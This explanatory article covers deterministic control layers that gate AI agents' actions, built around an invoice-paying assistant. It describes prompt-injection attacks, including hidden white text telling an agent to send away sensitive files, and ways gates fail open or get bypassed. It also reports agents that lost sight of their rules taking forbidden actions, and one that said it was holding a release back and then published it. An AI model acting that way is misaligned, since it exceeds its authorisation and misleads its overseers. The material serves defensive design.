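# Bounding an AI agent's uncertainty with a deterministic control layer

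## What does it mean to bound uncertainty instead of eliminating it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. A person can ignore a chatbot's reply, but an agent's output triggers file edits, e-mails, database queries or bank transfers. Because a language model can answer the same request differently each time, nobody can list in advance everything an agent will try.

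Bounding uncertainty means leaving the model as variable as it is and putting ordinary, fixed software between the agent and everything it can affect, rather than working on the model until its behaviour becomes predictable. This software, the control layer, lets an action take effect only if it falls within what someone with the authority to do so has permitted. It is still uncertain what the agent will try, but the range of possible outcomes is smaller. In *Deterministic AI Guardrails* (2026), a post on a Duke University blog, Toback describes the idea as familiar and only the urgency as new. That seems right, since the idea's main parts date from 1972 and 1975.

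For example, an assistant at a small company might read the mailbox where invoices arrive and pay them through the company's bank. The finance manager has authorised it to pay only suppliers on a list of names and account numbers, up to 2,000 euros per payment and 5,000 euros a day.

### The agent loop

Almost every agent runs the same cycle, which Bolin (2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. Software assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The software runs the requested tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model returns a message for the user with no further request. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. Bolin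 points out that the main output is often the code the agent has changed on the user's machine, and the closing message mostly confirms that work.

An episode (one complete run on one task) of the invoice assistant might go like this. The model requests the unread mail and gets back an invoice for 1,200 euros. It requests the supplier's entry in the list, then requests a payment, giving an account number and an amount. The bank's confirmation comes back as more text, and the model reports that it has paid the invoice.

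The model never interacts with the bank directly. It emits text in an agreed format, and other software reads that text as a payment request. A control layer sits between the model's text and the bank. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) leaves the model's internals out of its mathematics altogether. Its verification assumes only that the software around the model can intercept every tool call before it reaches the system it would act on. From here on, "planner" means the model together with its loop, the part of the agent that proposes actions.

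A planner that varies is worth tolerating because it can handle cases its programmers did not foresee. In an engineering post of December 2024, Anthropic distinguished workflows, in which programmers set the path in code, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use. A workflow could handle most invoices by opening the attachment, reading the total, comparing the account number and paying. It fails when a supplier sends a credit note, splits one invoice across two emails or types the amount into the body of the message. Anthropic's later guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*, attributes the strength of agents to their ability to recover from errors and adapt to intermediate results. An agent can notice that the attachment is missing and look for the second email. The same freedom lets it mistake a credit note for a bill and pay it, or pay one invoice twice, by a path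 no programmer wrote.

### A claim about every proposal

The gate is the part of the control layer that rules on each proposed action. It can allow the action, block it, replace it with another or escalate it to a person, and it computes its decision from a policy, which is a set of written rules. The policy is meant to express the scope, which is the set of actions, targets and amounts that someone has authorised for the task. The design goal is that every action that takes effect is in scope, whatever sequence of actions the agent proposes.

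*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026), a position paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, states the goal as a theorem. If the gate is correct, sits outside the model and checks every action before it runs, then "no sequence of LLM outputs" can cause an action that the policy denies. This includes sequences that no well-behaved model would produce and sequences written by an attacker who has taken over the planner. Bhattarai and Vu call this an authorization guarantee and say that it doesn't guarantee anything about the model's behaviour, so the model may still propose harmful actions.

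*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by language models, gives one version of the proof, in which the gate reads its rules from a digitally signed mission file. From these rules the gate computes A(s, t), the set of actions allowed in state s at time t, and it accepts only actions in that set. The planner can output any string, but it cannot forge the signature, so it cannot change the file or A(s, t). Every accepted action therefore belongs to A(s, t). Because this holds at each step, the whole executed plan is authorised.

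This argument is strong because it is close to a tautology. It doesn't depend on how the model works, so it holds for next year's model and for a model under an attacker's full control. The difficulty is in ensuring that its premises are true, namely that the gate's code is correct, that no path bypasses the gate, and that the rules match what their owner wanted.

For the invoice assistant, the s in A(s, t) has to include the total paid so far that day. A payment of 1,800 euros to a listed supplier is in the set if no other payments have gone out that day. After 3,600 euros of payments, the same request is outside the set because it would bring the total to 5,400 euros, which is over the daily limit. The gate has to calculate the running total from the payments it has let through. If it used the planner's figure, the planner could expand its own scope by making an addition error.

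A claim about how often the planner behaves well is different from a bound, even when the rate is high. Suppose that 99.9% of an agent's proposals are in scope and that the errors are independent. Over 300 tool calls, the chance of at least one proposal out of scope is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. Independence is a generous assumption, because an attacker who has found a wording that works can send it again. Bhattarai and Vu likewise object to saying that attacks succeed "only" 5% of the time, when one success is enough to leak a password.

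Frequencies still matter for judging whether the assistant is useful. A gate that blocks everything meets the design goal, but no payments go through. The claim about all proposals doesn't cover how often the assistant finishes the job, so Bhattarai and Vu propose two separate targets for usefulness. False blocks, where the gate stops a compliant action, should occur on fewer than 5% of benign tasks, and task success should drop by less than 10%. These are criteria for a future test, and the paper reports no measurements against them.

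### Three things that people call deterministic

Much of the confusion around "deterministic AI" comes from using "deterministic" for different things. It can describe the model's output, the gate's decision or the set of possible effects. The design goal requires the gate's decision and the set of possible effects to be deterministic, but not the model's output.

A model's output is deterministic if the same prompt always yields the same text. Hosted models often vary their output even at settings meant to prevent it. In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) ask which differences between two runs carry over into the next step, because they think whether the output is deterministic is the wrong question.

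In their worked example, a coding agent must add a check of IBANs (international bank account numbers) to a payment service. Before the run, people fix seven conditions and put the tests for them out of the agent's reach. For example, existing tests must still pass, changes must stay inside one directory, and any added software library must be on an approved list. The code differs from run to run, but the same conditions apply to every version. One run writes the check directly, another structures it differently, and both pass. A run that adds an unapproved library fails, even if its code works.

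The example also has a gap, which Mandl and colleagues acknowledge. A fixed check bounds only what its conditions cover, and none of the conditions here covers lowercase letters, so one accepted version may allow a lowercase IBAN while another rejects it.

The gate's decision is deterministic if the same action, under the same policy and in the same state, always gets the same verdict. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) illustrates this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When a user asks it to change a function, plain code checks whether the path is inside the project and whether the approval policy requires the user's confirmation before a write, then logs the result. An auditor can then replay the decision. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a start-up's paper on its own gate, includes a sample trace in which a proposed e-mail gets the verdict "defer", which sends it to a person.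 Replaying the same inputs gives "defer" again, and tightening the policy changes the verdict to a denial.

A gate could approve or reject permitted payments at random and still never release a forbidden one. The company would stay within its scope, but chance would determine which bills it paid. If the gate also handles permitted payments deterministically, test results are repeatable, and people can establish after an incident why a payment was released or blocked.

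On any given day, the assistant can only make payments to listed accounts, none above 2,000 euros and totalling no more than 5,000. If the same morning's mail goes through the planner twice, the payments may differ, but they always stay within these limits. Bounding uncertainty here means that the finance manager can state the worst outcome for the day, 5,000 euros paid to existing suppliers who were not owed it, even though she can't predict which payments the assistant will make.

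### Scope, capability and planted instructions

The assistant's bank login may well permit a transfer of any amount to any account in Europe. Its capability is what it is technically able to do, and its scope is the supplier list and the two limits. The control layer has to deal with every action that is within the assistant's capability but outside its scope. There are usually many such actions, because banks and e-mail providers did not design their permissions around one company's invoices. Ordinary access management does not keep the assistant within its scope because, as Fatmi observes, it determines who may act, but not whether a particular action should run. The bank treats the assistant as a legitimate user of the account whether it pays a supplier or a stranger.

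A planner can leave its scope through its own mistake or because of prompt injection, which is text in the data an agent reads that the planner mistakes for an instruction. Bhattarai and Vu describe a researcher who asks an agent to summarise some papers, one of which contains white text on a white background. Human readers don't see this text, but the agent reads it, and it contains instructions to read sensitive files and send them away before finishing the summary. The attack works because instructions and data reach the model in one stream of text. Bhattarai and Vu compare it with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor to a website types a database command into a form and the database runs it.

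An invoice mailbox is an obvious place to try this, since anyone can write to it. Suppose someone e-mails that finance has approved new bank details and that 1,900 euros must go to the new account today. The planner may well propose the payment. The gate looks up the account, does not find it on the list and blocks the payment. This check does not depend on recognising the e-mail as fraudulent, or on the e-mail at all.

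A cleverer e-mail contains a false invoice for 1,900 euros in the name of a listed supplier, with that supplier's real account number. If the planner proposes this payment, the gate allows it because it follows the finance manager's rules. Bhattarai and Vu distinguish authorization security (no action outside the permissions) from overall safety (no harmful outcome of any kind), and claim only the first. For example, someone with permission to send e-mail can still send a harmful message.

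### Where the idea comes from

In 1972 the United States Air Force wanted to let people with different security clearances share one computer. The older defence of keeping outsiders away from the machine did not protect against a user who was allowed to log in and could run any program he wrote. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported an expert panel's recommendation to presume that the user is malicious and to check every attempt by his program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what he may do. Anderson called this the reference monitor. The mechanism that does the checking must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

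The study measures a real machine against these. On the Honeywell HIS 635, a hardware register kept each user's program inside its own stretch of memory. To read or write a file, though, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system was also too large for anyone to verify as the monitor itself, at between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. Agents have a similar gap. Bolin mentions that the Codex sandbox, which limits what commands can reach, covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that users attach from other servers have to enforce their own limits.

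The Air Force had "tiger teams" that tried to break into systems, and every known attempt had succeeded. Anderson argues that if an attempt did fail, the only permissible conclusion would be that the security of the system is unknown. The security of an agent that has resisted a thousand injected e-mails is likewise unknown. No finite set of trials covers all sequences of proposals, so a claim about all of them has to be based on an argument about the mechanism.

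Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles for such mechanisms. The best known is least privilege, under which every program and every user should run with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. The invoice assistant has to read mail and request payments. It has no need to edit the supplier list, delete messages or open the payroll, so whoever sets it up should not give it those tools. Least privilege shrinks the capability before the gate has anything to rule on, and a mistake in the gate then costs less. (Their glossary, confusingly, uses "capability" for an unforgeable ticket that proves a right of access, and some work on agents has inherited that sense.)

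Another of the eight principles, fail-safe defaults, explains why the finance manager keeps a list of suppliers to pay rather than a list of fraudsters to avoid. A supplier mistakenly left off a list of permissions goes unpaid and calls to complain. If the manager relied on a list of prohibitions and left off a fraudster, the company could pay the fraudster and quite possibly nobody would notice.

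Saltzer and Schroeder also point out that preventing all unauthorised use is hard because it is a negative requirement, and proving it means showing that every possible threat has been anticipated. They warn that concentrating on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat can create false confidence in the system around them. Anderson's monitor already depended on conditions it did not enforce, including correct user identification, physical security and working hardware. The invoice assistant's gate likewise depends on a list of account numbers that somebody has to type in.

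## Why not make the model itself predictable and obedient?

A gate is software that somebody has to write, maintain and trust, so it is fair to ask whether a better model would make it unnecessary. Developers can try to make the model repeatable, so that the same prompt always yields the same text, or obedient, by training it and writing the rules into its prompt. There is good work on both, and a company that runs agents should probably want both, but the finance manager could not derive her limit of 5,000 euros a day from either.

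### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score z. The serving software converts the scores into probabilities proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature, and draws a token at random. If two tokens score 2 and 1 and the rest have negligible probability, the first has a 73% chance at T = 1 and an 88% chance at T = 0.5. At temperature zero the software skips the draw and takes the top-scoring token, which should make the output repeatable.

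In practice, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, reports a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

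The differences start with rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab shows that multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives exactly the same result each time. This rules out the explanation many engineers assumed, that the order varies because the processor runs thousands of calculations in parallel and these can finish in any order.

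A server processes requests from different users together in a batch. Its low-level routines add numbers in whatever order is fastest for the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. Someone who sends the same prompt at a quiet moment and again at a busy one can therefore get scores that differ in their last digits.

Those digits matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared 32,640 next-token choices that a small model made both alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed in 62, and in all 62 the two highest scores had been less than 0.05 apart. But one changed token alters the input for every token after it. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found that most pairs of runs of the same request hardly matched again after they diverged.

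### Removing the variation

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is a set of routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the routines increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. The developers of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving models, have since adopted the approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that in SGLang's own tests, one group of prompts gave up to 18 different outputs over 50 trials in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode.

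Estimates of the slowdown from deterministic inference vary. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts SGLang's overhead at about 34%, while *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a loss of up to 52% of throughput for some models. Gond and colleagues measured a server running 11 requests at once. Its throughput fell from 931 tokens a second to 415 when one request needed repeatable output, because the whole batch had to use slower routines. Their alternative generates text at full speed, recomputes it in a fixed order for the requests that need repeatable output, and goes back to the last matching token if the results differ. They suggest that the slowdown may be why operators use deterministic inference mostly for debugging and verification.

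Training can also help a little. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty penalised a model during training whenever its two leading scores were close. Changed tokens fell by 35%, and the share of answers that differed between the two batch sizes fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The largest rounding difference did not change, so any near tie that remained after training could still flip, and consistent output was not guaranteed.

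### Repeatable but not predictable

If every model were perfectly repeatable, it would be easier to find bugs and reconstruct incidents, because people could rerun the failing prompt and see the same behavior. But the finance manager still wouldn't know what the assistant will do tomorrow.

Determinism guarantees that a model will give the same output for the same prompt, but it does not show what the model will do with a different one. An agent's prompt includes whatever its tools have returned so far, and Mandl and colleagues point out that deterministic inference does not remove this source of variation. An invoice assistant whose prompt includes each day's mail might never see the same prompt twice. Testing every possible prompt is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens.

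Making a model deterministic also doesn't make its answers good. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), a paper on how numerical formats change a model's output, states that "a repeatable but wrong model remains wrong". For example, a deterministic model that falls for a fraudulent e-mail falls for it every time it gets the same prompt, which makes the attack more reliable.

### Do workflow constraints make agents repeatable?

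Another way to get repeatable runs is to constrain the agent's steps rather than the arithmetic. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, first measured how much agents vary without constraints. Six models from 2024 and 2025 ran each of 19 office tasks ten times at temperature 1, using simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same call. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for the arguments passed to them. Of the pairs of runs that diverged, 60% did so within the first two steps.

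Task settings with a consistent tool order succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the others. Variation in the arguments did not predict failure, so Yagubyan calls it benign. That may well be true when one run looks up "Alice" and another looks up "alice". But in the invoice assistant, the account number and the amount are arguments, so two runs can call the same tools in the same order and send money to different people.

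Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, tested whether constraints make an agent's runs more consistent. The software fixed the sequence of steps, allowed one tool per step, checked each tool's output and limited retries. Two small open models each ran two tasks 100 times: calculating expected losses on twelve loans and classifying ten contract clauses. Dhage measured the share of runs whose complete record matched the most common one.

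The constraints raised this share from 0.42 to 0.55 for one combination of model and task, lowered it for two others (from 0.79 to 0.68 and from 0.56 to 0.38), and made no significant difference to the fourth. The results were mixed because tools, steps and results were already almost identical between successful runs. The record also included the model's plan in its own words, so "load_document" in one run did not match "Load Document" in another.

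So Dhage made the model submit its plan as a list of steps and tools, which software checked before any tool ran. The share of matching runs rose to 1.000 in three combinations and 0.980 in the fourth, although the paper's abstract reports 1.000 for all four. Part of the gain comes from a change in measurement, because the software now logged the checked list instead of the model's wording. The model also had very little left to decide, with four fixed steps and one tool for each. Both tasks are workflows in Anthropic's sense. The experiment is decent evidence that code outside a model can make a simple process repeatable, but it provides little evidence about tasks whose steps nobody can list beforehand.

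Mandl and colleagues define a projection π that keeps only the properties of a result that later steps depend on. Two results y and y′ are equivalent if π(y) = π(y′). For a payment, π might keep the account, the amount and the invoice number, and drop the wording of the assistant's closing message. The agent's behavior can vary freely until its result reaches an exit check, which compares π(y) with a preset list of conditions.

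When the check should happen depends on what the variation can affect. A draft in an isolated folder can be checked after the agent has finished, but a bank transfer has to be checked before the money leaves. If a result is easy to check and undo, Mandl and colleagues would give the agent a lot of freedom and accept results automatically. If it is hard to check and impossible to undo, they would either require a person's approval or use no language model at run time. This seems sensible, but they have not tested it, and they have no general method for choosing π.

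### What happens when an agent loses sight of its rules

Obedience is a more promising goal than repeatability, because a model that reliably followed its instructions would stay in scope even on inputs that nobody had tested. It could also follow rules that no one knows how to write as code, such as "ask me if anything about an invoice looks odd". *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers some of the most direct evidence on whether instructions can be relied on to this extent.

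The researchers, from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, gave five models ordinary jobs in 16 domains, such as sorting a mailbox, issuing refunds or recovering a failed software release. There was no attacker, and the agent could always finish or stop without breaking a rule. They varied three factors:

- Goal pressure: the task came with a deadline or similar urgency, or without one.
- Constraint degradation: partway through, software replaced the history of the episode with a summary that kept the goal and the progress but left out the prohibitions. Agent software often summarises in long episodes, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text.
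- Unsafe opportunity: late in the episode, a tool became available that worked but was out of scope.

A run counted as a violation only if an unauthorised action took effect. Considering one, or attempting one that the environment blocked, did not count.

In one task, the agent had to prepare a plan for returning a production system to an earlier version. Its instructions were not to carry out the plan, and to wait for the release owner if a trial run failed. The trial failed. One model changed the production system on its next turn when its summary mentioned only the goal, the failed trial and an available earlier version. When the summary kept the instructions, the same model asked the release owner for permission.

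The first study crossed all three factors in six domains, for 1,200 runs. Pooled over both levels of pressure, with 300 runs in each row, the results were:

| Rules still in the model's context | Out-of-scope action available | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 9.33% |
| No | No | 0% |
| No | Yes | 55% |

Pressure mattered much less. It raised the rate from 49.3% to 60.7% when the rules were missing and the action was available, and one of the five models did slightly better under pressure.

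Ying and colleagues then tested ten new domains in only the worst case, with pressure, missing rules and an available out-of-scope action. Of these 250 runs, 62% ended in a violation. When they repeated all 250 with the original rules in view, none did. Finally, they tested a summary that kept the rules, using 100 new runs in four of the ten domains. None of these runs ended in a violation, compared with 87% when the summary left the rules out. However, the 87% comes from runs already counted in the 62%, and the four domains are the ones where violations had been most frequent.

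### Two ways to get to zero

Restoring the rules reduced violations from 62% to zero while the forbidden tool still worked. This is a good reason to keep the rules in the model's context, and doing so takes almost no effort. Any software that summarises an agent's history should copy the prohibitions word for word.

The absence of violations in the ten later domains gives only limited support for relying on agents to follow rules. In the first study, agents broke rules that were in full view in 28 of 300 runs, so the later result can't be generalized to all agents. Even in the later domains, zero violations in 250 independent runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. The actual runs were also less varied than 250 independent runs would be, because they were five repeats of each of fifty pairings of model and domain.

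When no out-of-scope action was available, violations were zero with or without the rules. The setup guaranteed this, because a violation required an unauthorised action to take effect and none could, so the result has no value as an experimental finding. That guarantee makes it a more useful guide to design than the other zero result, since it doesn't depend on the five models, the wording of the prompt or the number of runs. It favours removing the agent's ability to take out-of-scope actions.

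In the experiment, the researchers could simply leave out the tool that made the violation possible. The invoice assistant, however, needs the same transfer tool for every payment. A call that pays a supplier differs from one that pays a stranger only in the account number, so the company can't remove the tool and still pay its bills. The gate therefore has to inspect the arguments of each call and block any that are out of scope.

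All of this happened with simulated tools, and the researchers removed the rules on purpose. The 55% and 62% therefore measure what these models do once the rules are gone, not how often ordinary summaries lose them. It is also a bit harsh to call a model disobedient for breaking a rule it could no longer read. The practical worry is that nobody may notice. In one run, the agent reported that it was holding a release back, then published it on the next turn.

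The study had no attacker either. Attackers who can keep rewording their attacks generally get past defences that consist only of prompt instructions.

### What better training is good for

Supporters of training argue, fairly, that a better model proposes fewer out-of-scope actions and so needs the gate less often. The ten-domain study by Ying and colleagues partly supports this. When the rules were missing, violation rates ranged from 30% for one model to 92% for another. Given the same bare summary in a content-moderation task, one model asked the policy lead for approval while another suspended five accounts. The study shows that the choice of model matters a great deal, but it does not establish that training caused the difference.

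A lower rate of out-of-scope proposals is useful even behind a gate. Each blocked proposal wastes a step, and each escalated one takes up someone's time. A lower rate also limits the damage if the gate has a flaw. Suppose an agent makes one out-of-scope proposal in 10% of 10,000 episodes, and a programming mistake causes the gate to miss one such proposal in 1,000. The expected number of violations is one. If better training cuts the 10% to 1%, the expected number falls to 0.1. This calculation assumes that the model's errors are independent of the gate's flaw. An attacker would look for the proposals that the gate misses, and in that case the average rate offers little reassurance.

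Training also matters for harms that the gate isn't designed to stop. For example, the gate lets through the false invoice in a listed supplier's name, so it helps if the planner detects that nobody ordered the goods.

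## How does a control layer decide on a proposed action?

The invoice assistant reads a bill from a listed supplier and proposes to pay 1,800 euros. This proposal is only text. Before any money moves, the control layer has to identify the action the text describes, check it against the finance manager's rules, and then pass it to the bank or refuse it.

*Methodology for Selecting Runtime Architecture Patterns for LLM Agents* (Srinivasan, 2026) divides this handover into four parts: a proposer, a verifier, a commit step that makes the action take effect, and a reject signal for actions that fail the check. Srinivasan calls the contract among them the stochastic-deterministic boundary because it separates a model's variable output from ordinary software. In the invoice example, the planner is the proposer and the gate is the verifier. According to *Production Agent Architecture Methodology*,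 a summary of the paper, five widely used open-source agent frameworks all have such a boundary, but often only implicitly.

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) expresses a similar split as two independent functions. One selects an agent and returns the action that agent proposes. The other takes the current state, the proposed action and the time, and computes the next state, including the updated log and the queue of actions waiting for human review. A company could therefore change how its agents propose actions without changing the code that decides what happens to those actions.

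### One payment, step by step

For the 1,800-euro payment, the full sequence could look like this:

1. The planner emits a payment request in an agreed format, with an account number, an amount and an invoice number.
2. The control layer translates the request into a standard form, for example with no spaces in the account number and the amount in cents.
3. It looks up which agent is making the request and for whom, the current supplier list, and the total paid so far that day.
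4. The gate evaluates the policy on these inputs, checking the account against the list and the amount against both limits.
5. The gate returns its verdict, which here is to allow the payment.
6. An executor, a separate program that holds the bank login, sends the payment.
7. The control layer logs the action, the inputs and the verdict, and the planner receives the bank's confirmation as text.

The information in step 3 has to come from somewhere the planner can't write to. The gate should ignore a field in the request that marks the payment as approved by the finance manager, because the planner may have copied that claim from an e-mail.

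*Agentao* (2026), a paper on software for running tool-using agents, assigns steps 1 and 6 to different components. One runs the conversation with the model and delegates tool calls to the other, which executes them. Fatmi's description of Faramesh gives the most detailed account of the steps in between. Faramesh places what he calls an Action Authorization Boundary between an agent's reasoning and the outside world. Everything the agent does before the boundary, including planning and choosing tools, produces only proposals. Fatmi deliberately left out any check on whether the agent's intentions were good.

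On a single Apple M1 workstation, translation, policy evaluation and logging together took a median of 2.24 milliseconds, and 95% of decisions took less than 9.61 milliseconds. A language model often takes seconds to write the proposal, so the check adds almost no delay.

### Two spellings of one action

The same payment can be written in different ways. The account number may contain spaces or lowercase letters, and the fields may come in any order. If the gate compared raw text, these differences could change its decision. An extra space would stop a listed supplier's account number from matching the list, and the company would fail to pay a legitimate bill. With a list of prohibited accounts, the error would be worse, because an extra space would let through a payment to a fraudster.

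Fatmi's sample trace contains three versions of one e-mail request. The second lists the fields in a different order, and the third has a stray space after the message and an extra empty field. Faramesh reduces all three to the same string of bytes and computes a hash from it, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes. The policy applies to this standard form, so all three get the same verdict. In a test of 10,000 requests, the hash was the same every time.

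The translation can also wrongly treat different actions as the same. Dropping a trailing space is harmless in an e-mail, but it could change a password. Number formats are more dangerous for the invoice assistant. In Germany "1.900" means one thousand nine hundred, while an English-language program may read it as 1.9. If the gate used the English reading and the bank used the German one, the gate would approve a payment of 1 euro 90 and the bank would send 1,900 euros. Enough of these payments would empty the account while the gate's running total barely rose. The safest translation rejects any amount it could read in two ways.

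Faramesh's claim that actions with the same meaning always get the same standard form therefore holds only if its programmers anticipated the variations. Anticipating them is realistic for a payment with three fields but much harder for a shell command.

### Why errors must block

The control layer has no verdict if the supplier list fails to load, the policy contains a typing mistake, or the gate takes too long to respond. Its designers must decide in advance what happens to the payment in these cases. A system that blocks the action fails closed, and one that lets it through fails open.

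*Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of how requirements get lost when one agent hands work to another, shows how easily a checker can fail open. One of its checkers is a language model that must return its verdict in a fixed format. If the software can't read the verdict, the study counts it as "no flag", because a monitor with no verdict would behave the same way. That is a reasonable way to model a monitor that only raises alarms, but in a gate, any bug that prevented a readable verdict would let the action through. An attacker who found that a very long invoice number crashed the check could use one to get past it.

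In Fatmi's tests, all 200 timeouts and uses of an emergency stop ended in a denial or a referral to a person. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, which describes a policy engine for agents, similarly has any runtime error return a denial. The denial carries a reserved error code, so the operator can distinguish a broken gate from a forbidden action. The engine also leaves the action unchanged after an error, which avoids passing on a half-edited request.

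Failing closed reduces availability. If the supplier list is unavailable all morning, nobody gets paid that morning. For invoices this is clearly the better error, since the company can pay a bill in the afternoon but may never recover money sent to a stranger.

### Executing exactly what the gate checked

Even after a correct verdict, the executor can do something different from what was approved if anything relevant changes in the short gap between the check and the execution. For example, a payment request might name the supplier instead of the account. The gate looks up the supplier and finds an approved account number. A second later, the payment tool looks up the supplier in a different file, where someone has changed the number. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

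Faramesh uses signed permits to ensure that the executor runs only the action the gate allowed. When the gate allows an action, it issues a permit that contains the action's fingerprint, the version of the policy and a fingerprint of the state. The executor runs an action only if it comes with a valid, unexpired permit for that exact fingerprint. Changing an account number in the action, for example, changes the fingerprint, so the permit no longer matches.

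Fatmi tried to bypass the gate in several ways. Calling a tool directly, reaching it through a different software library and reusing an old permit for a new action each failed in all 10,000 attempts, and using a permit from an outdated policy failed in all 50,000. Fatmi ran these tests on his own executor on one machine, so they are weak evidence about attacks he didn't think of. The paper's coverage figure is also hard to interpret. The paper defines coverage as one minus the share of execution attempts in which an action ran without a valid permit, and reports 0.9993 in normal operation. By that definition, about 7 in 10,000 attempts got around the gate. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberately injected faults and malformed requests, so the figure probably counts every attempt without a valid permit, even if it was blocked. If so, it doesn't match the paper's definition.

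The fingerprint also prevents accidental double payments. When 64 processes sent a million copies of one request, Faramesh never executed it twice. But the company may want to make two identical payments, such as for cleaning in March and April. If the request contains only the account and the amount, both payments have the same fingerprint, and the system would treat the April payment as a duplicate. Including the invoice number distinguishes them, but a planner that invents a new invoice number can then pay the same bill twice.

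### What the log entry needs to contain

Faramesh records each decision before the executor acts. An entry contains the action's fingerprint, the policy version, the state's fingerprint, the verdict, the time, and a fingerprint of the previous entry. Altering an old entry therefore breaks its link to the next one, which an auditor can detect.

A tamper-evident log can still lack the information needed to reconstruct a decision. *DEMM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for records of agents' decisions, tests whether a stored record contains enough to work out the verdict again, including under a different policy. For the invoice assistant, an auditor needs the amount, the account, the limits in force and the total already paid, not just "payment blocked at 10:42". The company has to keep the state as well as its fingerprint, because the fingerprint can confirm that a saved copy is genuine but can't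 be used to recover the total.

Rerunning the gate on these inputs gives the same verdict, but a language model that rereads an unchanged log can produce different results if its version or prompt has changed. Srinivasan calls this replay divergence. For instance, if a language model uses the payment log to prepare the monthly accounts, rerunning it after an update in April could change the figures for March. *DEMM-Bench* avoids the problem by recomputing only the decision, without calling the model again.

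### Writing a rule in AgentSpec

The policy itself can be ordinary program code, but a dedicated language makes it easier for people to read and review. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present one in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In their introductory example, a user asks an assistant to send 100 dollars to Bob. The user means his or her son, but the assistant might know more than one Bob. The rule looks like this:

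```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger makes the rule run just before any transfer. The exclamation mark means "not", so the condition is true when the recipient is not a family member. In that case the agent pauses and the user decides whether to continue. A rule with several conditions takes effect only if all of them are true. Each condition is a small function that a programmer (or a language model) has to write, and the rule is only as reliable as those functions.

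The control layer can also stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have a language model reconsider the plan. A rule that calls for reconsideration does not have a fixed outcome, because it returns the decision to a model.

AgentSpec allows an action if no rule applies to it, the reverse of the fail-safe defaults that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. For the invoice assistant, a developer can work around this with a rule that blocks every transfer unless the account is on the supplier list. But if someone later gives the assistant a tool for setting up direct debits, that rule will not apply, and the assistant can use the tool without restriction until somebody writes a rule for it.

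Wang and colleagues evaluated AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. According to their counts by category, the agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. The paper's headline figure is over 90%. The difference seems to come from two categories, with 28 and 30 programs, where no rule applied because the agent had written code without the requested flaw. Without them, the share is 91%. The rules did worst on side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak secrets indirectly, for example through how long a program takes, and flagged only 3 of 25. Wang and colleagues then inspected the 333 flagged programs by hand and let 58 run because they judged them harmless.

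The second agent controlled a household robot. Without rules, it completed up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category, such as pouring water onto a laptop, but it completed none once rules were added. One rule blocked pouring unless the target was on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks that the robot completed from 58.62% to 54.26%.

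With the rules in place, self-driving cars complied fully in all eight test scenarios. One scenario shows that blocking an action is not always safe. A car had stopped in the fast lane behind an obstacle and failed to change lanes, which was itself a violation. Refusing an action leaves a moving car doing something else, so the gate needs a safe action to substitute for the one it blocks.

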